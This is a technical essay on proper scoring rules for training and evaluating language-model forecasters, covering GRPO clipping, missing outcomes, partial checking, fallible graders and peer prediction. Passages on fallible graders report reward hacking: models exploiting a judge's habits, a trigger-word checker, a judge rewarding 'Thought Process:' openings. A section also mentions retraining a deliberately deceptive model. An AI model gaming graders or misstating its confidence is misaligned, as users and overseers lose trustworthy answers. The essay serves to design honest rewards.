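The log score stays proper if a developer limits the report itself to between 0.001 and 0.999, as Turtel and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues instead raised the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.001 whenever it was lower, and they show that this makes the score improper. If a forecaster's credence is 0.9995, reporting 1 gets the same minimum score as reporting 0.9995 when the event doesn't happen, and a slightly better score when it does. The advantage is only about 0.0005 here, but it grows when a question has many unlikely options that the forecaster can all set to zero.

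Invalid answers also need a score, which should be no better than the worst valid score. Suppose a developer uses the Brier score and gives an unreadable answer −0.2. An honest report of 0.5 scores −0.25, so training would favour unreadable answers on the hardest questions. Turtel and colleagues gave invalid answers −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the log score, so invalid answers never scored better than a valid forecast.

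"Clipping" also refers to a different part of GRPO, which limits how far one batch of forecasts can change the model. This limit appears harmless here. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial test, the methods that did not divide by the group's standard deviation kept an ECE of 0.008 or less even when the limits were very tight.

### Rewards that depend on the group

Subtracting the mean is safe because one forecast cannot change another forecast's score. Some developers deliberately make rewards depend on the other responses, for example by adding a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction then changes the objective. A response that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward, so GRPO penalises an effect that a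 developer who cares about the whole group would want to reward.

In their main experiment, a model answers survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the aim is for its answers to occur in the same proportions as those of real respondents. The reward for each answer is twice the share of respondents who gave it, minus the share of the other sampled answers that match it. The expected reward is highest when the model's proportions equal the survey's, and it falls below that maximum by the squared distance between them, as the expected Brier score does.

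In a group of two samples, the deduction for matching is the same for both, so subtracting the group's mean cancels it. This leaves only the popularity of each answer, so the model does best by always giving the most common one. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Where respondents split 60 to 40, the formula that Gao and colleagues derive predicts that a trained model will split 80 to 20 with groups of four and about 73 to 27 with groups of eight. Under this formula, the model's split never gets closer to the respondents' than 70 to 30, however large the group.

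Before training, a model with 9 billion parameters had a squared distance of 0.20 from the survey results. GRPO raised this distance to 0.49 with two samples per group and lowered it only to 0.18 with eight. A corrected version, which rewards each answer for what it adds to the group's total reward, lowered it to 0.08 with either group size. Ordinary Brier and log rewards do not have this problem, but a developer can introduce it by adding a bonus for varied forecasts.

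### Checking a training run

A developer who trains with a proper score still has to check the advantages, because they determine what the model learns. One direct test is to take a sample of the model's forecasts, assume a true probability such as 0.7, and draw many outcomes at that probability. The developer then computes each forecast's average advantage over those outcomes, with every penalty, limit and rescaling used in the real run. If some other forecast has a higher average advantage than a forecast of 0.7, the run is not proper. The test should cover several probabilities and stages of training, since standard GRPO can pass it at the start, when the forecasts are widely spread.

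This test does not cover any penalty that the code applies outside the advantage, such as GRPO's penalty on distance from the reference model. A short trial on events with known probabilities, like Bereket and Leskovec's 20 categories, would include that penalty. During the real run, the developer should track a proper score and calibration on questions kept out of training. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, accuracy was almost the same for all four methods, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the fault.

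## Questions that are only sometimes resolved

Scoring a forecast during training requires knowing the outcome, but many outcomes are never recorded. A deal may collapse without an announcement, a reviewer may have time to check only some of a model's answers, or a company may drop a project and never learn how it would have done. Missing outcomes can change which report scores best, even if every recorded outcome is correct. Whether this happens depends on how the scored forecasts are selected.

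An honest report still earns the highest expected score when a coin toss decides which forecasts are scored. A developer who scores a random half of all forecasts and gives the rest 0 halves the expected score of every report, so the ranking of reports stays the same. The developer does need more questions to get equally precise measurements.

### When the outcome decides

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3, and a program reads the news to find out whether it happened. The program records every yes, because the event makes headlines, but only half of the noes, because a lack of coverage often leaves the outcome unclear. Out of 100 such questions, it records 30 yeses and 35 noes and drops the other 35. The answer is yes for 30 of the 65 recorded questions, so the report with the best expected score is about 0.46.

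In general, if the program records a share r₁ of the yeses and a share r₀ of the noes, a forecaster with credence p expects

p × r₁ × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × r₀ × S(q, 0).

Under any strictly proper score, the best report is

p r₁ / (p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀),

which is the probability of a yes given that the question resolves. It equals p only if r₁ and r₀ are the same.

A developer who drops ambiguous questions from a training set can therefore teach a model to give a probability of 46% when the chance is 30%. Testing on held-out questions from the same source will not reveal the problem, because noes are missing there too and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the developer knows what share of yeses and what share of noes get recorded, counting each recorded no twice corrects the reward in this example. Usually nobody knows these shares, because calculating them requires the missing outcomes.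 A practical alternative is to investigate a random sample of the unresolved questions by hand and give extra weight to those that can be resolved, so that they represent the rest.

Tests of forecasting models often have this bias because researchers use past questions with known answers instead of waiting months for real events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test set compiled in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 has the opposite bias, because only a yes can settle it early. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way.

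Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers rarely report that an unremarkable event didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset by exploiting shortcuts in them. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This makes r₁ and r₀ equal, but it leaves fewer questions, and a test held in 2025 could not include questions about 2036.

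How much a forecast counts can also depend on the outcome. Good Judgment Open, as Sempere and Lawsen described it in 2021, averages a forecaster's daily Brier losses over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen, and the question stays open for up to a year. If the event happens, the reports from those two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it, and the forecaster can safely report 0 for the remaining 50 weeks. So r₁ is 1, r₀ is 2/52, and the best early report is 0.74 instead of 0.1.

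Dividing by the question's planned length instead of the number of days it was open removes the distortion. The company behind the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and had raised it during an earlier forecasting programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that other participants had voted against a correction.

A forecaster's impatience can have the same effect, even on a platform that scores everything properly. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who expected many points if an antitrust question resolved yes and thought he would probably no longer care about his score by the time it could resolve no.

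In the extreme case, where r₀ is 0, the best report is 1 for any event that is possible. The public comes close to this case when it looks back at forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison over an earthquake that had killed 309 people, after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that always predicting a disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy if forecasts are judged only when disasters happen.

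A simulation with 10,000 observations illustrated this. One forecaster made perfect use of the available information, while another added 2.5 to each of the first's forecasts. Over all the observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the second. On the largest 5% of observations, the second forecaster's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the first.

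An evaluator who cares most about extreme events has safer options. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by counting the floods across all days with an 80% flood warning. The evaluator can also ask forecasters for the probability that rainfall will exceed each of several levels, and give the high levels more weight whether or not that much rain falls. Lerch and colleagues favour weighted scores of this kind, which remain proper. They saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later proposed one.

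### When the report decides

Grouping by forecast works well for examining a finished record. It is riskier as a rule for choosing which forecasts to score, because a forecaster who knows the rule can switch groups by reporting a different probability.

Checking answers takes a lot of work, so a developer might check only the confident ones, where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose a reviewer checks only answers with a reported probability of 0.8 or higher, and each checked answer receives its Brier score. The model's best report then depends on the score given to unchecked answers.

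| Value of an unchecked answer | Best report at a credence of 0.6 | Best report at a credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything below 0.8 | anything below 0.8 |
| −0.16 | anything below 0.8 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose a model's answers are checked only when it reports a probability of at least 0.8. If unchecked answers score 0, the best possible Brier score, the model should avoid checks by always reporting less than 0.8. If they score −1, the worst possible, it should seek checks, because even with a credence of 0.1, reporting 0.8 has an expected score of −0.58. Giving unchecked answers −0.16, the expected score of an honest report of 0.8, removes any incentive to cross the threshold in either direction. However, the model still has no incentive to be honest below 0.8, where every report gets the same score.

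Adding a constant to a proper score is harmless when every report gets a score, but not when some answers go unchecked. If a developer sets the reward to one minus the Brier loss, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and gives unchecked answers 0, the result is the case in the bottom row of the table. Leaving unchecked answers out of training also implicitly gives them a value. In group-relative training, an answer left out of the update has the same effect as one with an advantage of zero, so it is treated as average for its group.

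The developer can fix the incentive by giving every report some chance of a check and dividing the score by that chance. For example, the reviewer could check all reports of 0.8 or higher and a random tenth of the rest, multiply the scores in that tenth by ten, and give unchecked answers 0. If c(q) is the chance that report q gets a check, the average reward for either outcome is

c(q) × S(q, y)/c(q) + (1 − c(q)) × 0 = S(q, y).

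Dividing each score by the chance that the answer is checked makes the expected score equal to the ordinary one, so the honest report is best again. The developer must know this chance, and it must never be zero, which rules out relying on users to complain about bad answers. The method also makes rewards noisier. If the reviewer checks only one in a hundred of the less confident answers, a wrong answer reported at 0.6 receives a penalty of 36 instead of 0.36 when it is checked.

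Partial checking is even harder when the forecaster benefits from a high report. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a teacher who asks students, who want high grades, to report the exam marks they expect on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher can retest only some of them. An obvious plan is to give untested students the mark they claim and to grade retested students with a proper score, such as 2sx − x² for a claim of x and a retest mark of s.

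This fails because a student who adds 0.01 to her honest claim gains 0.01 without a retest and expects to lose only 0.0001 with one. If the teacher retests each student with a fixed probability c, the student's best claim is too high by (1 − c)/(2c), which is about 0.06 even when nine students in ten face a retest.

Meir and colleagues show that this plan makes honesty best only if everyone is retested, even when the chance of a retest can vary with the claim. They extend the result to plans that give untested students their claim plus any fixed bonus, but this broader version appears to be too strong. With a bonus of 1, one can directly calculate a retest probability that makes honesty best for every student. It rises from 0 for the lowest claim to about 0.58 for the highest, so a higher claim brings a greater risk of losing the bonus.

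Their own solution makes the expected grade a proper score, even though the grade after a retest is not one. A student who claims x faces a retest with probability x. She gets x + 1/4 without a retest and 2s − 3/4 with one. If her true expected mark is t, her expected grade is

t² + 1/4 − (x − t)².

A student with a true expected mark of 0.6 can expect a grade of 0.61 if she claims 0.6 and 0.57 if she claims 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to a model's confidence in an answer, with s equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under this scheme, however, an honest student's expected grade can be up to 0.25 too high, some grades are negative, and the teacher has to retest half the class if the students' marks are evenly spread.

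### When the forecaster picks the questions

Forecasters on public platforms choose which questions to answer. If a platform ranks them by average Brier loss, an honest answer can hurt the ranking of even a forecaster who knows the exact probability. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average loss of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. A forecaster with an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, can expect to improve it only on questions with a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, so it would worsen the average in expectation.

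A report near one half raises the average loss whether or not the event occurs. With the same average of 0.16, this is true of any report between 0.4 and 0.6. A report of 0.55, for example, has a loss of about 0.20 even if the event occurs.

Skipping questions to lower an average loss also makes that average harder to improve, which encourages more skipping. Suppose a forecaster knows the probability of every question, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she answers everything, her average loss is 0.167. If the next season she answers only questions with an expected loss below 0.167, her average falls to 0.091, and applying the same rule again lowers it to 0.047. Her forecasts are no better than before. The probabilities she reports are honest, but her average can no longer be compared fairly with those of other forecasters, and users get no forecast from her on the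 most uncertain questions.

Some platforms compare each forecaster with the crowd. This adjusts for how hard a question is, but not for which questions a forecaster chooses to answer. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen. She beats the crowd by only 0.0025 if she reports 0. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by about 0.05 or more on average, so a good forecaster who wants a high average does better to skip the question, because answering it would lower her average.

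Adding up the advantages instead of averaging them removes that problem but rewards copying. Suppose two other forecasters report 0.5 and 0.9. Their average loss is 0.13 if the event happens and 0.53 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the question can report the average of their forecasts, 0.7, for a loss of 0.09 or 0.49, which is 0.04 lower than the others' average either way. Metaculus used a different formula that also favoured answering many questions. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster there, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median.

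The simplest remedy is to require an answer to every question. If that is impractical, Sempere and Lawsen suggest treating each unanswered question as if the forecaster had reported the community median, and averaging over all questions. Skipping a question then gives the same score as reporting the median. If a forecaster's credence differs from the median by d, answering honestly lowers her expected loss by d², so she never expects to score worse by answering. The drawback is that whoever answers first gets no extra credit. A benchmark for language models could do the same, entering the base rate wherever a model gives no answer.

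### When a decision hides the alternatives

People often want forecasts to help them choose between actions, and then they see the result of only the action they chose. A company might ask an expert how likely each of two marketing campaigns is to reach a sales target, and run the one with the higher reported probability. The expert's report affects which campaign runs but not how well either would do.

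Suppose campaign A would succeed with probability 0.6 and campaign B with probability 0.1. If the expert is honest, the company runs A, and his expected Brier score is −0.24. If he instead reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the company runs B, and his expected score rises to −0.09. He scores higher because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success, and a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer benefits in the same way.

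The remedy is again a bonus of 1 for success. An honest report then earns 0.36 on average for A and 0.01 for B, so the expert wants the company to run A, the better campaign. But he can report any number below 0.6 for B without affecting his payment, so the company learns A's true chance of success but only that B's is lower.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, prove that a company can reward honest reports on every action if each action always has some chance of being chosen. The company could run the campaign with the higher report 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divide the expert's score by 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which one ran. The division cancels the chance of each campaign running, just as it cancels the chance of a check. The expert's expected score is then −0.24 for A plus −0.09 for B, whichever the company prefers, so he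 gains nothing by steering its choice. No score can be strictly proper if some actions have no chance of being chosen and changing the reports on them would not change the decision.

With this solution, running the worse campaign one time in twenty lowers the company's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.575. Running it one time in a thousand would lower the chance less, but would multiply the score on those rare occasions by a thousand. The company must also actually take the worse action on those occasions, which is unacceptable when that action is dangerous.

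In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a company can learn from an expert whose recommendation it always follows. They prove that, besides the recommendation itself, the company can strictly reward an honest report of only the expected value of the recommended action's results. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would favour actions with predictable results. For example, under a form of the Brier score that gives 1 for a perfect prediction, the expert expects a score of 0.1 from an action with ten equally likely outcomes and 1 from an action with a certain outcome, even a bad one.

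If an action can only succeed or fail, this limit loses no information, because the expected value determines the probability of success. With more possible outcomes, the company cannot pay the expert to reveal, for example, the chance of a ruinous loss without giving him a reason to recommend the wrong action.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. The company offers the shares at rising prices, and the expert buys until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth. The point where he stops reveals his estimate, and owning shares makes him want the project to do well. If each share pays 1 for success and the prices run evenly from 0 to 1, these purchases are the same bets that make up the Brier score. At those prices, the expert expects a profit of 0.18 if he recommends campaign A and 0.005 if he recommends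 B.

With several experts, the company might prefer to pay each one for improving on the previous report, as prediction markets do. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which this fails. Actions A and B have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, but the latest reports are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. An expert who corrects the report for B to 0.75 earns nothing, because the company still chooses A. If she reports 0.81 for B, the company switches to B, and under the Brier score with a bonus for success she expects to gain about 0.20. Chen and Kash suggest occasionally picking an expert at random and paying her the full score for her own report. She would then expect 0.64 from reporting truthfully and 0.56 from reporting 0.81 for B, but each such payment would add to the company's costs.

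## Grading by a fallible judge

Even after a question resolves, a program or model that grades a language model's answers rejects some right ones and accepts some wrong ones. A proper score computed from those grades rewards the language model for reporting the probability that its answer will be marked correct, which can differ from the probability that it is correct.

### The best report under random errors

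Let e₁ be the chance that a grader marks a true claim false, and e₀ the chance that it marks a false claim true. A forecaster with credence p then expects a mark of "true" with probability

m = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀.

The score S(q, y) now uses the grader's mark as y instead of the true outcome, so the best report under any strictly proper score is m, the probability that the grader marks the claim true. Suppose the grader marks 10% of true claims false and 20% of false claims true. At a credence of 0.9, the best report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Its expected Brier score is −0.141, which is higher than the −0.146 expected from honestly reporting 0.9.

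The same formula can be written as m = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p, so grading errors compress the probability scale. Here reports run from 0.2 to 0.9, and a credence of 0.1 calls for a report of 0.27. The scale is compressed towards e₀/(e₀ + e₁), which is two thirds in this example and one half when the two error rates are equal.

The log score penalizes confident forecasters most for grading errors. Suppose every claim in a set is true, but the judge marks 10% of them false. A model that reports 0.999 on each claim averages −0.69, whereas reporting 0.9 would average −0.33.

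The squeeze keeps the reports in the right order, and a user who knew the error rates could work back from 0.83 to 0.9. But a test that relies on the same grader will not reveal the problem, because the model that reports 0.83 looks perfectly calibrated, while the model that honestly reports 0.9 looks overconfident by seven percentage points. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that a larger test generally does not remove this bias, and that a majority vote among several graders may not either. In their experiments with fixed classifiers, adjusting the probabilities to fit the faulty labels could make them less accurate about the true ones. *LWCal* (2026) also finds standard recalibration methods unreliable when the labels contain errors. Its method gives less weight to labels that contradict the classifier's own score, which helped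 at moderate error rates but risks discounting correct labels when the classifier is confidently wrong.

### Errors the model can predict

A checker that compares text may reject "1/2" because the reference answer is "0.5". Suppose a model is correctly certain of all its answers, but the checker rejects 10% of them. If the rejections are random, the model does best to report 0.9 every time, for an expected Brier score of −0.09. If the checker rejects exactly the answers written as fractions, the model can get a perfect score by reporting 0 on fractions and 1 on everything else. Its reports then predict whether the checker will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is right, and a user who sees a confidence of 0 will throw away a right answer.

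A model that chooses its answers can also exploit the judge's habits. Let m be the probability that the judge accepts an answer. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer minus the Brier penalty, a model that reports m as its confidence has an expected reward of m². An answer with a 90% chance of being right and an 83% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.69. A wrong answer in a style that the judge accepts 95% of the time has an expected reward of 0.90 when the model reports 95% confidence.

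*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in the training of language models and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 76% to 72%. In another, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted responses with the trigger "python" got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 86% under a clean checker. A model trained with a judge that tended to approve generic openings responded with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

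The training results that Gupta and Joshi compile concern accuracy, and there appears to be no direct evidence on a language model's stated confidence. The formula suggests that confidence is more fragile than accuracy. If a model cannot tell which 40% of the questions have flipped rewards, its best report is 0.58 when its credence is 0.9 and 0.42 when its credence is 0.1, so random errors that lower accuracy by four points would leave its stated confidence nearly useless. The closest theoretical result is for classifiers: *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, for one class of random label errors, training on a strictly proper score preserves accuracy in the long run but not calibration to the true labels. It warns that a model can therefore look robust on a test of accuracy alone when its probabilities are unreliable.

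### How often automatic graders err

Programs that apply fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, whereas model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions. The table uses error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for mathematics graders. The last three columns are calculated with the formula above, assuming random errors.

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Best report at credence 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
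|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The model judge distorts reported confidence most when confidence should be low, which is when a user most needs a warning. For an answer with a 0.1 probability of being correct, the judge's grades reward a reported confidence of 0.39. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, and accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

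A model grader makes far fewer errors if it has a reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. On two sets of harder questions in ordinary language, recent models with a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. When the leading judges had no reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they marked as correct.

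These figures apply to questions with a single right answer, and filtering for such questions removed more than half of the original set. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn to fool the matcher, for example with vague answers. Training a model on the matcher's grades would reward it for doing so.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a resolver for news questions. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent search the web, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent settles disagreements. A human forecaster checked 100 of the system's resolutions and found four errors: a wrong yes, a wrong no, and two answers to questions that should have been cancelled because the required data did not exist. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The developers tested their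 own system, but they published the errors.

Even a few errors matter for unlikely events. If the checked sample had the same 29% share of yeses as the full set, one error in each direction would mean the resolver marked about 3.4% of the true yeses as no and about 1.4% of the true noes as yes. The best report on an event with a 1% chance would then be about 2.4%. These error rates are very uncertain because each is based on a single error.

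Researchers who train or measure confidence usually accept the grader's verdict without checking it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines correctness as an automated verifier's verdict. As a comparison for their own forecaster, Ye and colleagues trained a model to state an answer and a confidence, and used a judge with 4 billion parameters to decide whether the answer matched the reference. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), a study of overconfidence, did check its judge, GPT-4o-mini, against people on 100 responses. It reports a Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.82. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judge would misgrade roughly 9% of them, enough to make an honest report of 0.95 look overconfident by eight percentage points.

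### Correcting the score for known error rates

If the evaluator knows e₁ and e₀, it can change the payments so that honesty is best again. Let T be the payment for report q when the grader marks the claim true, and F the payment when it marks the claim false. The aim is for the average payment on a true claim to equal S(q, 1), and the average payment on a false claim to equal S(q, 0):

(1 − e₁)T + e₁F = S(q, 1)

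e₀T + (1 − e₀)F = S(q, 0)

To find T, multiply the first equation by 1 − e₀ and the second by e₁, then subtract. The terms in F cancel, and T is left with the factor (1 − e₀)(1 − e₁) − e₀e₁, which simplifies to 1 − e₀ − e₁. The same method gives F. The results are

T = [(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

F = [(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen adapted these formulas from work on training classifiers with faulty labels. They prove that the corrected score has the same expected value as the original proper score would have with perfect grading. The table shows this for the Brier score, with a credence of 0.9 and the error rates of 10% and 20%.

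| Report | Expected score, uncorrected | Payment if marked true | Payment if marked false | Expected score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.141 | 0.065 | −0.877 | −0.095 |
| 0.90 | −0.146 | 0.104 | −1.039 | −0.090 |
| 1.00 | −0.170 | 0.143 | −1.286 | −0.100 |

The honest report again has the best expected score, −0.09, the same as it would have with a perfect grader. Individual scores can fall outside the usual range of the Brier score.

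The correction makes single scores noisier because it divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁. In the example, an honest forecaster's scores have 3.2 times the variance they would have with perfect grading, so an evaluator needs 3.2 times as many questions to measure the average equally well. With the error rates of the model judge in the earlier table, the evaluator would need over seven times as many. If e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, the grader is equally likely to mark a true claim or a false claim "true", so no correction is possible. In practice the sum should be well below 1. The formulas also work when the sum is above 1, where the marks are still informative but the grader is more likely to mark a false claim "true" than a true one.

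*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) discusses a more general form of this correction for faulty weather measurements, due to Ferro, and proposes an alternative with less variance. The alternative averages the ordinary score over the possible true values, given the recorded value. The evaluator needs the distribution of the true values to do this, and one who knows only the base rate would distort the incentive. With a base rate of 0.7 and the same error rates as before, a mark of "true" means a 91% chance that the claim is true, and a mark of "false" means a 23% chance. A forecaster with a credence of 0.9 then does best to report about 0.80, because the evaluator's estimate of the outcome depends partly on the base rate.

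Wrong estimates of the error rates also shift the best report. If the evaluator assumes that the grader rejects 20% of true claims when it actually rejects 10%, the best report at a credence of 0.9 is (0.83 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.05, so the forecaster should claim certainty. Under the log score, the expected reward then grows without limit as the report approaches 1.

Error rates that are right only on average cause the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of its questions and 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter. Suppose a test has equal numbers of these hard and easy questions, the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, and the evaluator corrects for the average rejection rate of about 25%. A model with a credence of 0.9 then maximizes its expected score by reporting about 0.61 on hard questions and 1 on easy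 ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of cases, but to estimate performance, not to reward confidence.

Developers have tried similar corrections on right-or-wrong rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that correction improved reasoning under both artificial and real grading errors. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real graders at one to three percentage points over a rule-based reward. They add that such a correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

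### Finding the error rates

The direct way to estimate an automatic judge's error rates is to have people grade a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct a model's reported accuracy, with a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the human-graded sample and the test set. The sample has to be fairly large. If people confirm that 100 answers are right and the judge rejected ten of them, its estimated rate of rejecting right answers is 10%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

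Hanada and Futami show that two graders can be enough to estimate the graders' error rates without any correct labels. They split the cases into groups with low and high predicted probabilities. In each group, they count how often the first grader says yes, how often the second does, and how often both do. These six frequencies determine six unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the share of true cases in each group. The method assumes that the shares differ and that the graders' mistakes are independent given the true answer. But model judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones.

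Random human checks can also correct the reward without an estimate of the error rates. Suppose a person checks each answer with probability c. The model always receives the score based on the automatic mark, and if the answer is checked, it also receives the difference between the correct score and that score, divided by c. On average, the total equals the correct score, even if the model can predict the judge's errors. This method again increases variance. With c = 0.05, a true claim reported at 0.9 and wrongly marked false would bring a correction of 16 Brier points if a person checked it.

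### Scoring against other forecasters

For some questions, nobody can supply a correct grade, even for a sample of them. *Peer prediction* scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses the example of product reviews. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a reviewer has a pleasant experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% with a bad one.

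Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would not keep them honest. A reviewer who has an unpleasant experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next person will have a pleasant one, so she would earn more by claiming that hers was pleasant. Miller and colleagues turn her review into a forecast of the next person's review and give her the log score of that forecast. The forecast chance of a pleasant review is 54% if she reports an unpleasant experience and 71% if she reports a pleasant one. After an unpleasant experience, her expected score is therefore higher if she is honest (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

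Honesty is her best response only if the other reviewer is honest. Suppose everyone always reports a pleasant experience. A reviewer who does the same scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while one who reports an unpleasant experience scores −0.62. So nobody has a reason to deviate, and the reviews carry no information about the product. Everyone also scores higher than under honest reporting, where the average is about −0.63.

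Later methods remove the advantage of such empty agreement by comparing reports across many similar questions. Liu and colleagues build one from their corrected score. For each forecaster, they pick a peer at random and flip a coin weighted by the peer's probability, so that a report of 0.8 comes up "true" 80% of the time. The coin serves as a fallible grader, and they estimate its error rates from the pattern of reports on all the questions. If everyone reports the same number, the coin carries no information and everyone gets 0. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, so this is the lowest possible score. (With a Brier score that runs from −1 to 0, it would be the highest.)

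When the peers' reports are informative, honest reporting scores highest, provided each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question. The evaluator also has to know whether more than half of the claims are true, because otherwise it cannot distinguish honest reports from reports in which everyone has swapped true and false. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the scores reflected actual accuracy better than those from other methods that don't use the outcomes.

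This method also requires the forecasters' evidence to be independent given the truth. Copies of one language model would badly violate this requirement. If training gave them all the same error, their reports would agree with one another despite being wrong.

*Proxy scores* replace the missing outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as the average forecast of a crowd. Liu and colleagues explain that this preserves the incentive to be honest if the estimate is unbiased. Under squared error, a forecaster's best report is the value she expects the proxy to take. If her credence is 0.9 but she expects the crowd's average to be 0.7, her best report is 0.7, so the proxy discourages her from reporting knowledge the crowd lacks.

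*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. A model's reward is the amount by which seeing its answer raises the log score of a separate model, called the expert, at predicting another model's answer. If all the models give the same empty answer and the expert has come to expect it, the reward is zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool is large and varied enough.

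One experiment used peer prediction to train a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. An ordinary model judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was over a hundredfold. These experiments scored answers, so they do not show whether peer prediction would produce accurate probabilities.

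### Scoring written text

People usually express their beliefs in sentences. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to convert text into a form that a proper rule can score. They test this in a course where students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews some of the same submissions.

1. The language model summarises the instructor's reviews of one homework problem as a list of points, such as whether the proof is complete.
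2. It records whether each of the instructor's reviews agrees with each point, disagrees or does not mention it. The frequencies serve as base rates.
3. It converts the student's review into the same form.
4. A proper rule scores the student's entries against the instructor's.

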